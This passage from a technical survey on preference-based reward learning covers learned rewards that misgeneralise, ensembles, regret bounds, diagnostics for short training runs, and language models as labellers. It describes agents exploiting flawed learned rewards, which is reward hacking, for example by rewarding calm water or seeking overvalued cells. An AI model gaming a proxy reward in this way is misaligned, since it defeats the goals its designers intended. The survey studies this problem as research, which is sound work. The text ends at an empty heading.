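The datasets fit this explanation. Segments from a run with 8 million steps clustered at high true rewards, while segments from a run with 1 million steps were spread much more evenly. But the team didn't test the cause directly, for example by adding early clips to the 8-million-step dataset and training new agents again. And in a small grid world, new agents did about as well when the first agent had trained for longer, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew. The team suggests that an agent in so small a world either finds the best policy or doesn't explore at all, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

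### Averaging several reward models

A second grid world shows how one wrong reward estimate can make a new agent fail. It has 400 cells in two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The first agent usually stays there, so the labels provide little information about the outside room. A neural network still assigns a reward to every cell, and some of its estimates for the outside room can be higher than any reward inside. The first agent may never find those cells, but a new agent trained to be optimal for the frozen reward will go there and stay.

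Across 20 seeds with a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the first agent, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With an ensemble of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The ensemble hardly affected the first agent, so the usual evaluation would have shown no benefit.

Averaging helps because different networks tend to make different guesses. Suppose each model's errors on 200 unfamiliar cells are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error is then typically about 2.7. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the largest error to about 1.2, which is less likely to exceed the real rewards inside. Real ensembles gain less because their members learn from overlapping data and can make the same mistake. In the feeding task, for example, all five would probably learn the signed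 distance, since it fits all the recordings. McKinney and colleagues tested ensembles only in the grid world, so we don't know whether one would have helped the new HalfCheetah agents.

### What can be proved

Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much a wrong reward can cost. Take one policy that is optimal for the true reward R and another that is optimal for the learned reward. The regret is the amount of true return lost by using the second:

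regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance on the chosen data, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward on that data, and γ is the discount factor. K measures coverage. It must be large enough that, at every time step, each policy's probability of making any given transition is at most K times that transition's probability in the data.

If a transition makes up 0.1% of the data but one of the policies makes it half the time at some step, K must be at least 500. If the data never contains that transition, as with the spinning arm, no value of K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee. The basic theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, though Gleave and colleagues extend it to continuous ones under a smoothness condition.

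The guarantee is weak in practice. Even when K = 1, its lowest possible value, the formula improves on the obvious limit (twice the largest possible return) only for distances below 0.125, and every distance in the table above is larger than that. *STARC* (2023) also objects that the theorem doesn't limit the kind of regret that usually matters, which is the loss relative to all the reward that was available.

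An upper limit doesn't prove that failures happen. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, constructed a case in which they do, however many labels there are. An agent chooses one of four actions, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. (Their version has a third feature, which is zero for all four actions.)

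| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of n comparisons, all but one are between A and B, which differ only in feature 2. The weight of feature 1 depends entirely on the remaining comparison, between B and C. If the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model, there is a 27% chance that this one label favours B, the worse action. The fitted weight of feature 1 is then positive, so the agent picks A or B instead of D and loses at least 1.0. Zhu and colleagues therefore prove that

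expected loss ≥ 0.1 for every n > 1

The reward model predicts new labels about as well as possible, since nearly all of them compare A with B. Adding labels of the same kind improves the estimate for feature 2, but the estimate for feature 1 still depends on a single label. The proof does need a labeller who sometimes errs, because an oracle would have labelled B against C correctly. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, the labels were correct but the recordings didn't distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one.

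Zhu and colleagues also prove that pessimism solves the problem in this example. A pessimistic agent estimates each action's reward at the low end of the range consistent with the labels, rather than using the best estimate. As labels accumulate, the allowance for error shrinks for D, which depends only on the well-measured feature, but stays large for A and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most C·log(1/δ)/√n for some constant C, so it approaches zero as n grows. This works because the labels cover the best action well. If the best action had depended on feature 1, a pessimistic agent could have rejected it for lack of evidence.

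Accuracy also seems to be an incomplete guide for language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the rewards are, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly.

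### Keeping the agent near the data, or labelling more of it

Tien and colleagues tried to stop agents from leaving the labelled data by penalising them for it. They trained a second network to distinguish labelled behaviour from the agent's behaviour, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths helped, and performance got worse, apparently because the agent found behaviour on which the second network was also wrong. This penalty relied on a network's estimate of what the labels cover, whereas pessimism in the four-action example relies on an exact calculation.

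Tien and colleagues also tried continuing to label during training, in a test they describe as preliminary. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten episodes from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and updated both the reward model and the agent. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the agent still performed poorly. This is surprising because continued labelling had kept reward hacking from lasting in the Atari experiments. The old recordings may have outnumbered the new episodes by so much that the corrections had little effect.

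Choosing informative comparisons may work better than adding more. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six grid-world tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water becomes calm only at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward calm water. The agent can then earn that reward by standing still anywhere.

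Their method, IMPEC, keeps the recordings in a ranked list. It picks the recording whose rank would give the reward model the most information, then finds its place by comparing it with a few others. Placing one recording in a list of 64 takes about six comparisons and yields a label against all 64. On a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's average return was 17.65, compared with 8.70 for the standard method with the same number of comparisons. Much of the gain came because the reward model learned the wrong cue in fewer seeds. The gains on two of the six tasks were small, and with five seeds Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". A single wrong answer could also misplace a recording and produce many wrong labels.

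### Remedies from 2026

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the learned reward is only correlated with the true one. The agent trains for the worst case among the rewards that fit a given correlation, and achieves better worst-case returns than an earlier method. The method requires a sensible guess at the correlation, and Tien and colleagues' results show how much the correlation can drop once the agent leaves the labelled data.

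*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each label. In the main experiment, a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. In the pick-up task, the larger cube is always red during training, so a reward model can fit every label using colour. The test then swaps the colours.

Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. It splits each clip's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training pushes the first part to account for the label and the remainder to be equal for both clips. The reward model also learns a second task with the same reason, in which the larger cube is always blue, so colour can't explain both sets of labels.

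| Reward model | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one task | 98% | 54% |
| Standard, two tasks | 95% | 60% |
| ReCouPLe, two tasks | 99% | 82% |

These are accuracies on the picking task, averaged over three seeds. All three models do very well on the original colours, and the difference between them shows only when the colours are swapped. Agents trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the standard two-task rewards. Adding reasons to only a quarter of the labels still gave 78% accuracy on swapped colours.

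With four tasks, ReCouPLe raised accuracy on picking from 71% to 77% but lowered it on pulling from 91% to 86%. When the reward model used camera images, where colour is more prominent, its accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose from 53% to 96% in the four-task version.

A program wrote both the labels and the reasons in these experiments, and in the cube tasks it always named the feature that mattered. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect. Reasons can't help if the labeller has a different goal from the intended one. Someone who values hitting the ball in Pong would give that as the reason, and the reward model would learn that goal more reliably.

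## Learned rewards in short training runs

The robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments trained for a million steps, long enough to find behaviour that their reward models overvalued. A run of 50,000 or 100,000 steps often fails earlier and for simpler reasons. The agent's return stays flat, or drops below that of an untrained agent, because the reward model has learned little or nothing about the task by the time the run ends. The learning curve alone doesn't show whether the labels, the reward scale or the run length is at fault.

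### A pole-balancing example

The following example is derived from the definitions, not from an experiment. A cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls, which ends the episode. A clumsy agent keeps the pole up for 20 steps and a good one for 200.

Any two 25-step segments of balancing have the same total reward, 25, whether the pole is steady or about to topple, so an oracle that can declare ties labels every pair a tie. A reward model that gives every step the same number fits these labels perfectly, whatever the number is. Because comparisons between equal-length segments cannot determine this constant, it keeps the value set by the random starting weights, and the agent's behaviour depends on its sign.

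| Learned reward per step | 20-step episode | 200-step episode | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −2 | −20 | dropping the pole early |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| +0.1 | 2 | 20 | keeping the pole up |

Discounting doesn't change the order. With a factor of 0.99, the two episodes in the first row score −1.8 and −8.7.

With a reward of −0.1, training can leave the agent worse than it started, because pushing the cart steadily in one direction makes the pole fall sooner than pushing it at random. With a reward of +0.1, the agent learns to balance the pole, and a researcher might credit the labels even though they contained no information. If both signs are equally likely at the start, about half of the seeds will succeed whatever the labeller does.

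The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, warns that learning one bit, the sign of the reward, is enough to solve this task. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train a preference-based agent on variable-length episodes.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of the reward's sign on a task with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or end the episode by entering the third. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Two implementations of an imitation-learning algorithm matched the expert in the +1 version but did worse than random in the −1 version. Another implementation of the same algorithm succeeded at −1 and failed at +1. These agents learned from demonstrations, so the results confirm that a wrong sign is harmful but don't show how often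 preference labels lead to one.

A reward of the wrong size can even appear to work. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that if reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode, an agent that gets a negative reward at every step will head for the goal just to stop receiving it.

Letting clips run past the fall, with the reward there fixed at 0, would solve the pole-balancing problem. A clip with 20 steps of balancing and five steps after the fall would then have a true total reward of 20 and lose to a clip with 25 steps of balancing. If the reward model gives each balancing step a reward of r, it predicts this preference with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5r)). At r = −0.1 the probability is only 0.38, so training on this label pushes r up, towards the correct positive sign.

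A person could label the original clips without this correction, because a wobbling pole looks worse than a steady one. On this task, an experiment with oracle labels would provide almost no evidence about how well human labels work.

### When every clip looks random

On most tasks, early clips do differ in true reward, but the differences may not be useful. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied which states to label when the budget covers only some of them. The most valuable labels were for states on the best route and for states that led back to it after a mistake. Their agents learned from recorded data with exact rewards, so applying this result to comparisons is an inference. Early in training, an agent that moves at random seldom follows the best route and returns to it only by luck.

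Random behaviour can provide very little information about the reward, as in one task from the *DERAIL* tests. The agent makes ten choices in a row, each between two options, and any wrong choice leads to a dead end with no reward. A random agent succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes. If an oracle compares 100 pairs of complete random episodes, there is an 82% chance that all 200 episodes fail, which makes every label a tie. Freire and colleagues found that the 2017 preference-based method earned lower returns on this task than methods that learned from demonstrations.

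An agent can also make the shortage worse. Before any labels arrive, the reward model's outputs come from random weights, and after a few dozen labels they are still close to random for anything outside the clips. Freire and colleagues describe how an agent can reach a state much better than any it has seen and then learn to avoid it. Suppose the best familiar state has a predicted reward of 0.5, while predictions for unfamiliar states vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The new state then has only about a 5% chance of getting the higher prediction. If its prediction is lower, training steers the agent away from it, no clip shows it again, and the reward model never gets the label that would correct the mistake.

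Freire and colleagues tried three changes to break this loop, with 15 seeds each. The most reliable was having the agent take a random action 10% of the time while recording clips for comparison, which gave average returns similar to the original method's or much higher. Slowing down the agent's learning helped a little on the ten-choice task. A bonus for behaviour that was rare in the labelled clips also helped on that task, but it did badly on two tasks with many possible states, where the agent apparently explored too much.

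PEBBLE addresses this problem by having the agent explore for 10,000 steps before labelling starts. In principle, the reward for reaching a state in this phase is −ln p, where p is the state's share of the agent's experience. A state that makes up 10% of that experience earns 2.3, and one that makes up 0.1% earns 6.9. Lee and colleagues found that this phase sped up learning and raised the final return on the four-legged robot, but they report the gain only as learning curves. *PB²* (2025) still starts with this kind of exploration, then draws its clips from several agents trained to behave differently.

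Exploration makes the clips more varied but doesn't make the agent competent. For example, a robot can fall over in many different ways without taking a step. Exploration wouldn't help at all in the pole-balancing example, because every pair of balancing segments would still tie.

### Pre-training the reward model on bad behaviour

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward model some knowledge before the first comparison. Their method, SDP, relies on the fact that random behaviour is nearly always bad:

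1. The agent acts at random for 50,000 steps.
2. The program gives every one of these steps the lowest possible reward, usually 0, and trains the reward model to predict it.
3. The agent starts learning with these steps in its memory and collects some new behaviour.
4. The labeller compares clips of the new behaviour, and training continues as in PEBBLE.

The reward model therefore starts by predicting low rewards for flailing, and the labeller doesn't use any of the label budget on it. The table shows final scores with an oracle's labels, averaged over five seeds. The first four tasks have a maximum return of 1,000, and the scores for the last two are success rates.

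| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walker | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Hammering | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |

PEBBLE received the same 50,000 random steps, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. On the walker, SDP's advantage also appeared well before the end of training. Scores averaged over all the evaluations in a run were about 150 without SDP and 370 with it. The runs lasted 500,000 or a million steps, so these results apply to training with few labels rather than to short training.

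Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE and three of its variants on nine tasks. SDP significantly improved the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations, and never made either significantly worse. However, with only five seeds, a real loss might not show up as statistically significant. The final average was lower with SDP in three combinations, for example 40% instead of 62% at locking a door.

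Several controls show where the gain comes from. Putting the random steps in the agent's memory with a reward of 0, without pre-training the reward model on them, gave an average of only 104 on the walker. Pre-training on made-up inputs instead of real steps also did worse, so the reward model has to learn what bad behaviour looks like, not just to output zero. Giving expert behaviour a reward of 0 made the method fail, as one would expect.

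SDP needs to know the lowest reward, and this can reveal more about the task than it seems to. In the pole-balancing example, every step earns 1, so the lowest reward is also 1. Pre-training the model to predict 1 would give its predicted rewards the right sign and could solve the task without any labels.

Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people. Fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning papers they surveyed had tested their method with people other than the authors. Twelve of the participants labelled the pole-swinging task, giving 48 labels for a run with SDP and 48 for a run without it. SDP again did better. Its average final return was 614 with labels from participants with a computing background and 649 with labels from the others, compared with 534 with the oracle's labels in the main experiment. The two experiments used different networks and run lengths, so this doesn't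 show that people's labels were better. It does suggest that the benefit from SDP seen with the oracle's labels also holds with people's labels on this task. The written instructions helped, since they told people to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, much as the true reward does.

### A target that moves at each refit

Even when the early labels are good, each refit of the reward model disrupts training somewhat, because it changes the reward the agent is trained to maximise. Stored experience keeps the old model's rewards unless the program recalculates them.

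Suppose an agent has stored 50,000 steps, split evenly between behaviours A and B, with rewards of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The reward model is then refitted and gives A 0.3 and B 0.6, but the stored steps keep their old rewards. After another 10,000 steps, split the same way, the average stored reward is 0.72 for A and 0.27 for B, so the agent still learns that A is better. B's average overtakes A's only after 100,000 new steps. By then a short run may have ended, and a program that refits every 20,000 steps will have changed the reward five more times.

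PEBBLE's relabelling puts B ahead immediately, which helps explain why it improved results on the four-legged robot. In the SDP experiments, leaving the random steps at 0 instead of updating them also hurt performance.

The agent's network for estimating the long-run value of each action was trained on the old rewards, and relabelling doesn't immediately update it. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises the correct long-run values by up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, even though the best behaviour in episodes of fixed length stays the same. The agent then spends part of a short run relearning values instead of improving its behaviour.

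### Accurate predictions, badly scaled rewards

Prediction accuracy depends only on which of two clips has the larger sum of learned rewards. Dividing all the rewards by 1,000 leaves accuracy unchanged but can stop the agent from learning.

The scale of a learned reward affects how an agent chooses actions in soft actor-critic, the algorithm that PEBBLE uses. The algorithm's bonus for varied actions has a weight α, and the agent chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value / α). Muslimani and Taylor started with α = 0.1. At that setting, if one action's value is higher by 1, the agent picks it more than 99.9% of the time. If bad scaling reduces the difference to 0.01, the agent picks it only 52% of the time, which is almost random. The algorithm adjusts α during training, but a short run leaves little time for that.

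The last layer of the reward model also affects the scale of the rewards. Muslimani and Taylor tried one version that limits rewards to between −1 and 1 and another with no upper limit, and found that the choice could make a large difference. They kept whichever gave the better final performance. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but someone teaching a robot a task without a known reward has no such score for choosing between them.

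*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a scaling problem that Rahtz ran into while reproducing the 2017 method. Training kept failing, although the reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout, and it took a couple of months to find out why. Images from the environment were used to train both the policy and the reward model, but Rahtz had forgotten to normalise them (put them on a standard scale) for the reward model. The program also had a bug in how it normalised the rewards.

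Rahtz gave the network the differences between successive frames instead of the frames themselves, and performance improved far more than it should have on such a simple task. Taking differences sets the unchanging background to zero, so the improvement suggested a problem with the scale of the inputs.

Later, while tidying the code, Rahtz found a mistake in the use of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The program was switching off different parts for the two clips in a pair, so it processed them differently. Correcting this completely broke training, yet the accuracy again looked the same. These are one person's experiences, without published accuracy figures, but they show why it is worth plotting the predicted rewards. Their average and spread would reveal a wrong sign or a tiny scale, which accuracy can't.

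### Correct rewards that teach slowly

Normalising the rewards fixes their overall scale, but a reward model can still give nearly equal rewards to the things the agent currently does, even if it ranks everything correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), by Razin and colleagues at Princeton, analyses this problem for language models, which learn by producing answers and making the highly rewarded ones more likely.

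The important quantity is reward variance, or how much the reward differs between the answers a model is likely to give. Suppose a model gives answers A and B about equally often, and a much better answer C only once in a million attempts.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Ranking | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.0 | all correct | 0.000025 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.7 | B and C reversed | 0.09 |

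The first reward model is more accurate, but it gives almost no reason to prefer B to A, and C is too rare to matter yet. The second quickly teaches the model to give B instead of A. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

when other factors stay the same. The first variance is 3,600 times smaller, so this minimum time is about 15 times as long.

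The second reward model works better only for a while, because once the language model gives B almost every time, the reward does not push it toward C. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model depends on where training starts, because one that gives clearly different rewards to the likely answers of one language model may give nearly equal rewards to those of another.

To test this, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters for six rounds through its training prompts, with three runs per reward. They used a published reward model as the true reward, so all the labels were synthetic. They also built a perfectly accurate reward with a low variance of 0.11 by shrinking the true reward's differences between answers while keeping the answers in the same order. Training on this reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the learned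 rewards, which were less accurate but had higher variance. In the first couple of rounds, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

Across six reward models (the five learned ones and the one built from the true reward), the gain in true reward after one round correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate reward, which had low variance, pulls the correlation for accuracy down, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

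The theorem is about language models, and robot agents use different learning algorithms, so the exact rate may not carry over, but the general problem does. An oracle's labels record only which clip is better, so the reward model may rank early clips correctly while giving them nearly equal rewards. A ranking of methods from a short run may then reverse in a longer one.

### Stopping too early

A short run can also end before a good reward has had time to improve the agent's performance. Suppose an agent trained on the true reward raises its score steadily from 0 to 900 over 300,000 steps and then stays there. Another agent is trained on a reward model that is useless for the first 100,000 steps and perfect afterwards.

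| Run stops at | True reward | Learned reward | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 150,000 steps | 450 | 150 | 0.33 |
| 300,000 steps | 900 | 600 | 0.67 |
| 400,000 steps | 900 | 900 | 1 |

The same labels look worthless, mediocre or perfect depending on when the researcher stops the run. The example is also optimistic, because the agent in it learns nothing harmful in the first 100,000 steps. An agent that has learned to lie still must first unlearn that.

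Labels often arrive too slowly for a short run. In Muslimani and Taylor's user study, people gave eight labels every 20,000 steps, so collecting all 48 took roughly 120,000 of the 300,000 training steps. If the first batch came at step 20,000, a 50,000-step run on the same schedule would have used only 16 labels, and the second batch would have guided only the last 10,000 steps.

Collecting all the labels earlier would leave more time to learn from them, but they would then all be judgments of near-random behaviour. In the 2017 ablation, agents trained only on labels collected at the start of training generally did poorly.

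A very early comparison with the true reward can mislead in the other direction. In the first round of the walker study, agents had normalised returns near 1 even though they had probably barely learned to run.

### Few published failures, and few seeds

Published examples from 2025 and 2026 of a learned reward lowering return in a short run are hard to find, but such failures may not be rare. Papers usually present methods that work and compare them with other preference-based methods, and researchers would probably treat a return below an untrained agent's as a bug to fix.

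The closest recent evidence is in the SDP results, which appeared at a conference in 2025. Without SDP, two of PEBBLE's variants failed in every seed after a million training steps, one at hammering with 7,500 labels and the other at opening a drawer with 1,000. These learned rewards evidently didn't help, but a success rate can't fall below zero, so we can't tell from it whether they did harm.

Two other baselines averaged 20% success at opening a drawer. The published error margin of 35 points fits one seed that always succeeded and four that always failed, in which case no single run was near the average.

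Rahtz found the same kind of instability in the dot-moving task, where one of three repeat runs succeeded. If each seed has a one-in-three chance of success, the probability that n seeds all fail is (2/3)ⁿ.

| Seeds | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 10 | 2% |

A researcher who runs three seeds would therefore see only failures 30% of the time and might discard a set-up that sometimes works. The one-in-three figure is itself very uncertain, since one success in three runs is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

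Comparing two methods takes more seeds than checking whether a single method can work. Suppose one method succeeds in a third of seeds and another in two thirds. With three seeds each, the worse method has a 32% chance of matching or beating the better one. With ten seeds each, the chance is 9%.

Extra seeds take a lot of compute, which is why researchers use so few. Rahtz needed about ten hours on 16 processors to train one Pong agent, so three seeds took about 480 processor-hours. Simple diagnostic tasks need much less compute, so Freire and colleagues could run 15 to 24 seeds on theirs.

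### A test that separates the causes

A researcher whose agent isn't improving can compare four groups of agents that differ only in their reward:

- the task's true reward
- a reward of zero at every step
- a random reward, from a reward model with its starting weights and no training
- the learned reward, updated as labels arrive

The random reward should come from a fixed network with different weights for each seed. Drawing a new number between 0 and 1 at every step would average out to a constant reward of 0.5, which favours long episodes. A zero reward can also favour long episodes if the learning algorithm adds a positive bonus for varied actions at every step, because longer episodes collect more of the bonus.

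All four groups need the same number of environment steps, including any steps before labelling. Counting those early steps can change the result considerably, because in a run of 100,000 steps, SDP's random phase would use half of the training budget. The groups should also use the same learning algorithm and settings, and the researcher should score all of them, along with an untrained agent, using the true reward.

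| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The true reward does no better than zero | The run is too short or the learning algorithm isn't working, so the test says nothing about the labels |
| The true reward does well, and the learned reward does about as well as zero | The learned reward is too flat, badly scaled or ready too late |
| The learned and random rewards give similar results | The labels have hardly changed the reward model |
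| The learned reward does worse than zero | The reward favours bad behaviour, perhaps because it has the wrong sign |
| The random reward often does as well as the true one | The task gives away the answer, for example by ending the episode at a failure |

Offline studies already use some of these uninformative rewards to check whether a dataset can be used to test labels. In online training, they also show how much the agent would have changed without useful guidance.

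If the learned reward does no better than a reward of zero, two checks can narrow down the cause. Rescaling the learned rewards to the same spread as the true reward tests for bad scaling. Training new agents on the finished reward model from their first step tests whether the model was ready too late. Success suggests that timing was the problem, but failure is harder to interpret because frozen reward models can mislead new agents even when the original agent did well.

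*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) is a partial example of such controls. On 11 simulated robot tasks, it compares its preference-based algorithms with an agent that had the true reward, with ten seeds and 95% confidence intervals. In the main tests, the algorithms received exact preferences instead of learning them from labels, so a poor result could come only from how the algorithm used the preferences, not from a badly fitted reward model.

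Running the learned-reward group twice, once with an oracle's labels and once with people's, would show whether the oracle predicts early failures as well as it predicts final returns. The oracle would not do so in the original pole-balancing task, because it would label every comparison a tie, while people could still see which pole was steadier.

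## Language models as the source of preference labels

A language model can label tasks that have no true reward. But unlike an oracle, it can misread a clip or favour the wrong quality in it, and it may repeat the same mistake on thousands of pairs.

### Turning a robot's movements into text

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, to label the movements of a simulated robot arm. Their method, RL-SaLLM-F, keeps PEBBLE's training loop but replaces the oracle:

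1. The program writes each 10-step segment as text, listing the coordinates of the gripper, the object and the target.
2. The language model reads the goal and both segments and picks the better one. The program asks again with the order reversed, and keeps the label only if both answers name the same segment.
3. The language model writes an imagined segment that starts in the same state as the preferred one but does the task better. The program checks its length and format, then records it as better than the real segment.

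The imagined segments address a problem that Tu and colleagues call "query ambiguity". Early in training, both segments in a pair usually fail at the task. In one pair from a button-pressing task, the arm drifts upwards in one segment and backwards to the left in the other. An oracle can still rank them, but a language model has little basis for choosing between them. When the team replaced PEBBLE's oracle with GPT-4o-mini and changed nothing else, the model's labels matched the oracle's on only 58.2% of pairs, and the agent performed poorly throughout training.

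Asking the language model twice raised the match to 64.8%, and adding imagined segments raised it to 72.3%. The imagined segments improved the agent, which then produced pairs that were easier to tell apart, but they didn't make the language model better at judging pairs.

The program discarded 34% to 38% of pairs because the two answers conflicted. Recording these pairs as ties instead of discarding them made the reward model worse, although ties had seemed to help B-Pref's four-legged robot. A tie in B-Pref meant the two segments' true rewards were close, whereas the language model may give conflicting answers even when one segment is much better.

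Across eight robot-arm tasks, with 2,000 queries and five seeds, RL-SaLLM-F did about as well as PEBBLE trained on oracle labels, and sometimes better. It matched agents trained on the true reward at pressing a button and opening a drawer, but learned more slowly than PEBBLE on some other tasks. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because only RL-SaLLM-F had imagined segments, and its success rate fell sharply without them. A fairer test would give the oracle-trained agent the same segments. The text given to the language model also contained exact coordinates, which a person watching a video doesn't have.

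A larger model, GPT-4o, gave more accurate labels on the drawer task and led to a better agent, but it cost about 20 times as much. It also declared more ties.

### Pooling several models

In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o ten times to write a short program that scores a whole clip. The programs differed in what they measured and how they weighted it. The programs then labelled every pair of clips without further calls to the language model.

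PrefCLM combines the programs' scores instead of counting votes. It converts each program's two scores into shares that add up to 1, and sets aside some belief for "undecided":

undecided = 0.3 × (1 − difference between the shares)

It divides the rest between the clips in proportion to their shares. Dempster's rule then multiplies the programs' beliefs together, drops the contradictory combinations and rescales what is left. Suppose one program scores two clips 8 and 2, while two others each score them 4.5 and 5.5. A majority vote picks the second clip, but Dempster's rule gives the first about 68% of the final belief, because one clear judgement outweighs two near-ties.

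This worked better than majority voting on the two tasks where the team compared them. Performance improved as the pool grew from one program to three and then ten, but hardly changed from ten to twenty.

On most tasks, PrefCLM's agents did about as well as agents trained with an oracle, and they did better at pressing a button and unlocking a door. They didn't beat the oracle's agents at walking and running, but Wang and colleagues argue, by their own judgement, that their cheetah ran more naturally, on two legs instead of hopping on its back leg. The true reward is for speed, so a score based on it can't reflect that difference.

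### Labels from images

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses a vision-language model to label pairs of images in two stages. The model first describes how well each image achieves the goal, then uses that description to choose the better one. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same procedure to recorded behaviour and drops the pairs in which the model finds no difference.

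A cheaper approach skips comparisons and uses the similarity between an image and the written goal as the reward. *Preference VLM* (2025) plotted this reward over an expert's successful attempt and found that it only partly tracked the expert's progress. The paper concludes that the similarity is too coarse a reward for tasks that involve handling objects, and it fine-tunes the vision-language model with human feedback.

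Tu and colleagues point out that a single image can't show whether an arm is moving towards an object or away from it. A better model wouldn't remove this limit on image labels. An oracle that adds up rewards over a segment doesn't have this problem, and neither does a person watching a clip.

### Human and AI labels for text

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made an early controlled comparison of human and AI preference labels for training language models. They had Google's PaLM 2 relabel pairs of answers that people had already labelled. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a language model. Human raters compared the two language models' answers with those of the model from which both had started.

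| Raters' verdict | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred its summaries to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Preferred its helpful replies to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Judged its replies harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, raters had no significant preference between the two trained models on summaries or helpful replies. The advantage of AI labels on harmlessness is harder to interpret because raters judged only whether each reply was harmless, and a model can do well by giving safe but useless answers.

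The AI labels matched the human labels on 78% of summary pairs. Lee, Phatale and colleagues compare this with the 73% to 77% agreement between people on the same dataset. The comparison favours the AI, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeller was very confident.

The reward model trained on AI labels predicted held-out human labels less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% on summaries), but the language models trained with them performed equally well. As in the robot experiments, the reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of the final result.

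### Fourteen datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter language model separately on each of 14 preference datasets and averaged its scores over several kinds of skill. Before this training, the model averaged 56.8. The best result, 61.0, came from UltraFeedback, in which a language model had rated each answer separately on several qualities. Another synthetic dataset, Nectar, reached 59.2, and the best human dataset reached 58.1. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena users lowered the average to 51.5, mainly because the safety score fell sharply.

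This doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the datasets also differed in size, questions and answers. The fairest comparison came from AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4's labels scored 56.9 and people's scored 56.2, but the GPT-4 set was twice as large. Two other synthetic datasets scored only 57.2. A language model also judged part of the evaluation, and it could favour answers that another language model would label as better.

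### A large reward model in place of the person

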